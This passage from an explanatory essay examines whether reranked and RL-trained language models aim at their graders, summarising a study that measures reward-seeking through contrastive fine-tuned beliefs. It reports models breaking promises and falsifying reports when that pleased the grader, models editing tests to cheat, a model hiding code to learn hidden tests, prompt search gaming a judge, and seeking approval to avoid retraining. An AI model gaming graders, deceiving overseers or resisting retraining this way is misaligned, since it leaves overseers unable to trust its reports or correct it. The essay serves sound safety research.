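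Real training isn't perfect, which weakens the limit further. A network doesn't store a separate probability for each answer, so what it learns from winners on some requests affects its answers to others. Wahi notes that changing a model's weights can make very unlikely behaviour both common and reusable across requests. Training also removes the record of rejected candidates, which engineers can look through in a reranker to see what the scorer is favouring. A model's weights are much harder to read.

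Changing the generator's instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Wahi describes a case in which an automatic prompt search found a prompt that used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

None of this shows that the generator aims at a high score. A model trained on winning answers may have learned only to give conditional advice or to use certain words. It could also have learned to infer which answers the scorer would rate highly and produce them. Either could lead to the same answers on the training requests.

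### Do trained models aim at their graders?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and they measure this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

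Even then, a model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. So the documents set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f).

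A model that follows its grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. It compares four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) in all six pairings, with three coding styles and two directions for each, which required 36 fine-tuned models per version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

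Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
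| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any of the documents, so the fine-tuning isn't the main cause of the 87%. The 9% is striking because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on whether it thought it would benefit from being honest. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

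Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose aims they knew more about. Two of these, trained by an independent group, Redwood Research, cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the average grader gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5 the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which was consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less strongly. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

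The results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 had no safety training, so we can't infer from them how common reward-seeking is in the models people use. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. There are signs of it elsewhere, though. In pre-release tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, which is much closer to the behavior of Turner's actor than to that of a generator that only samples.

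Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers models that seek a grader's approval only to protect some other goal, for example to avoid being retrained. This supports Turner's critics, because a model with slightly wrong values could still have a reason to look for the scorer's errors if a high score helped it keep those values.

### Whose goal is it?

None of these experiments used best-of-N, but their figures help separate the generator's aim from the scorer's influence. Suppose the late version of o3 writes 16 independent candidates, and the scorer can always detect whether a candidate breaks the promise.

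| What the generator believes its grader rewards | Promises broken without selection | Best-of-16, scorer prefers honesty | Best-of-16, scorer prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 87% | 11% | nearly 100% |
| Honesty | 9% | nearly 0% | 78% |

Without selection, the result depends on what the generator believes. With 16 candidates, replacing the scorer shifts the result by 78 to 89 percentage points, while changing the generator's belief shifts it by only 11 to 22. So the composite system can follow the scorer even when its generator is trying to please a different grader. In practice, a generator that wanted to finish the task might also hide the broken promise, which would give the scorer less influence than the table shows.

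Following the scorer in this sense is weak evidence of having a goal. Changing a sieve's mesh changes which stones come through, but the sieve isn't trying to collect stones of any size. We normally expect something with a goal to try another way when the first one fails, and plain best-of-N doesn't do this. If all 16 candidates are bad, it returns the least bad one, and the next 16 will be no better on average. Its objective, the log-percentile rank, also changes whenever the generator does.

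Replacing the scorer and then running the generator alone helps locate any goal. A generator that only samples will write the same answers as before, so any earlier tendency towards high scores came from selection. One trained on winning answers will still favour answers the old scorer would rank highly, which is better described as a habit than as a goal of the composite system. A reward-seeking generator will change its answers once it learns of the new scorer, before any selection, so the generator has the goal and would have it without the reranker.

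The case for saying that the composite system has a goal of its own is stronger when the scores affect what the generator tries next. The method from Tomihari and Ichikawa described earlier does this in a small way, by sending the verifier's criticisms back to the generator when no candidate looks good enough. Replacing the verifier there would change the new attempts as well as the choice among them, even if the generator didn't aim for high scores and the verifier couldn't write a solution. Any persistence in pursuing high scores would then come from the loop between them. But that loop runs only briefly, on one request, and can raise the score only by producing a different answer.
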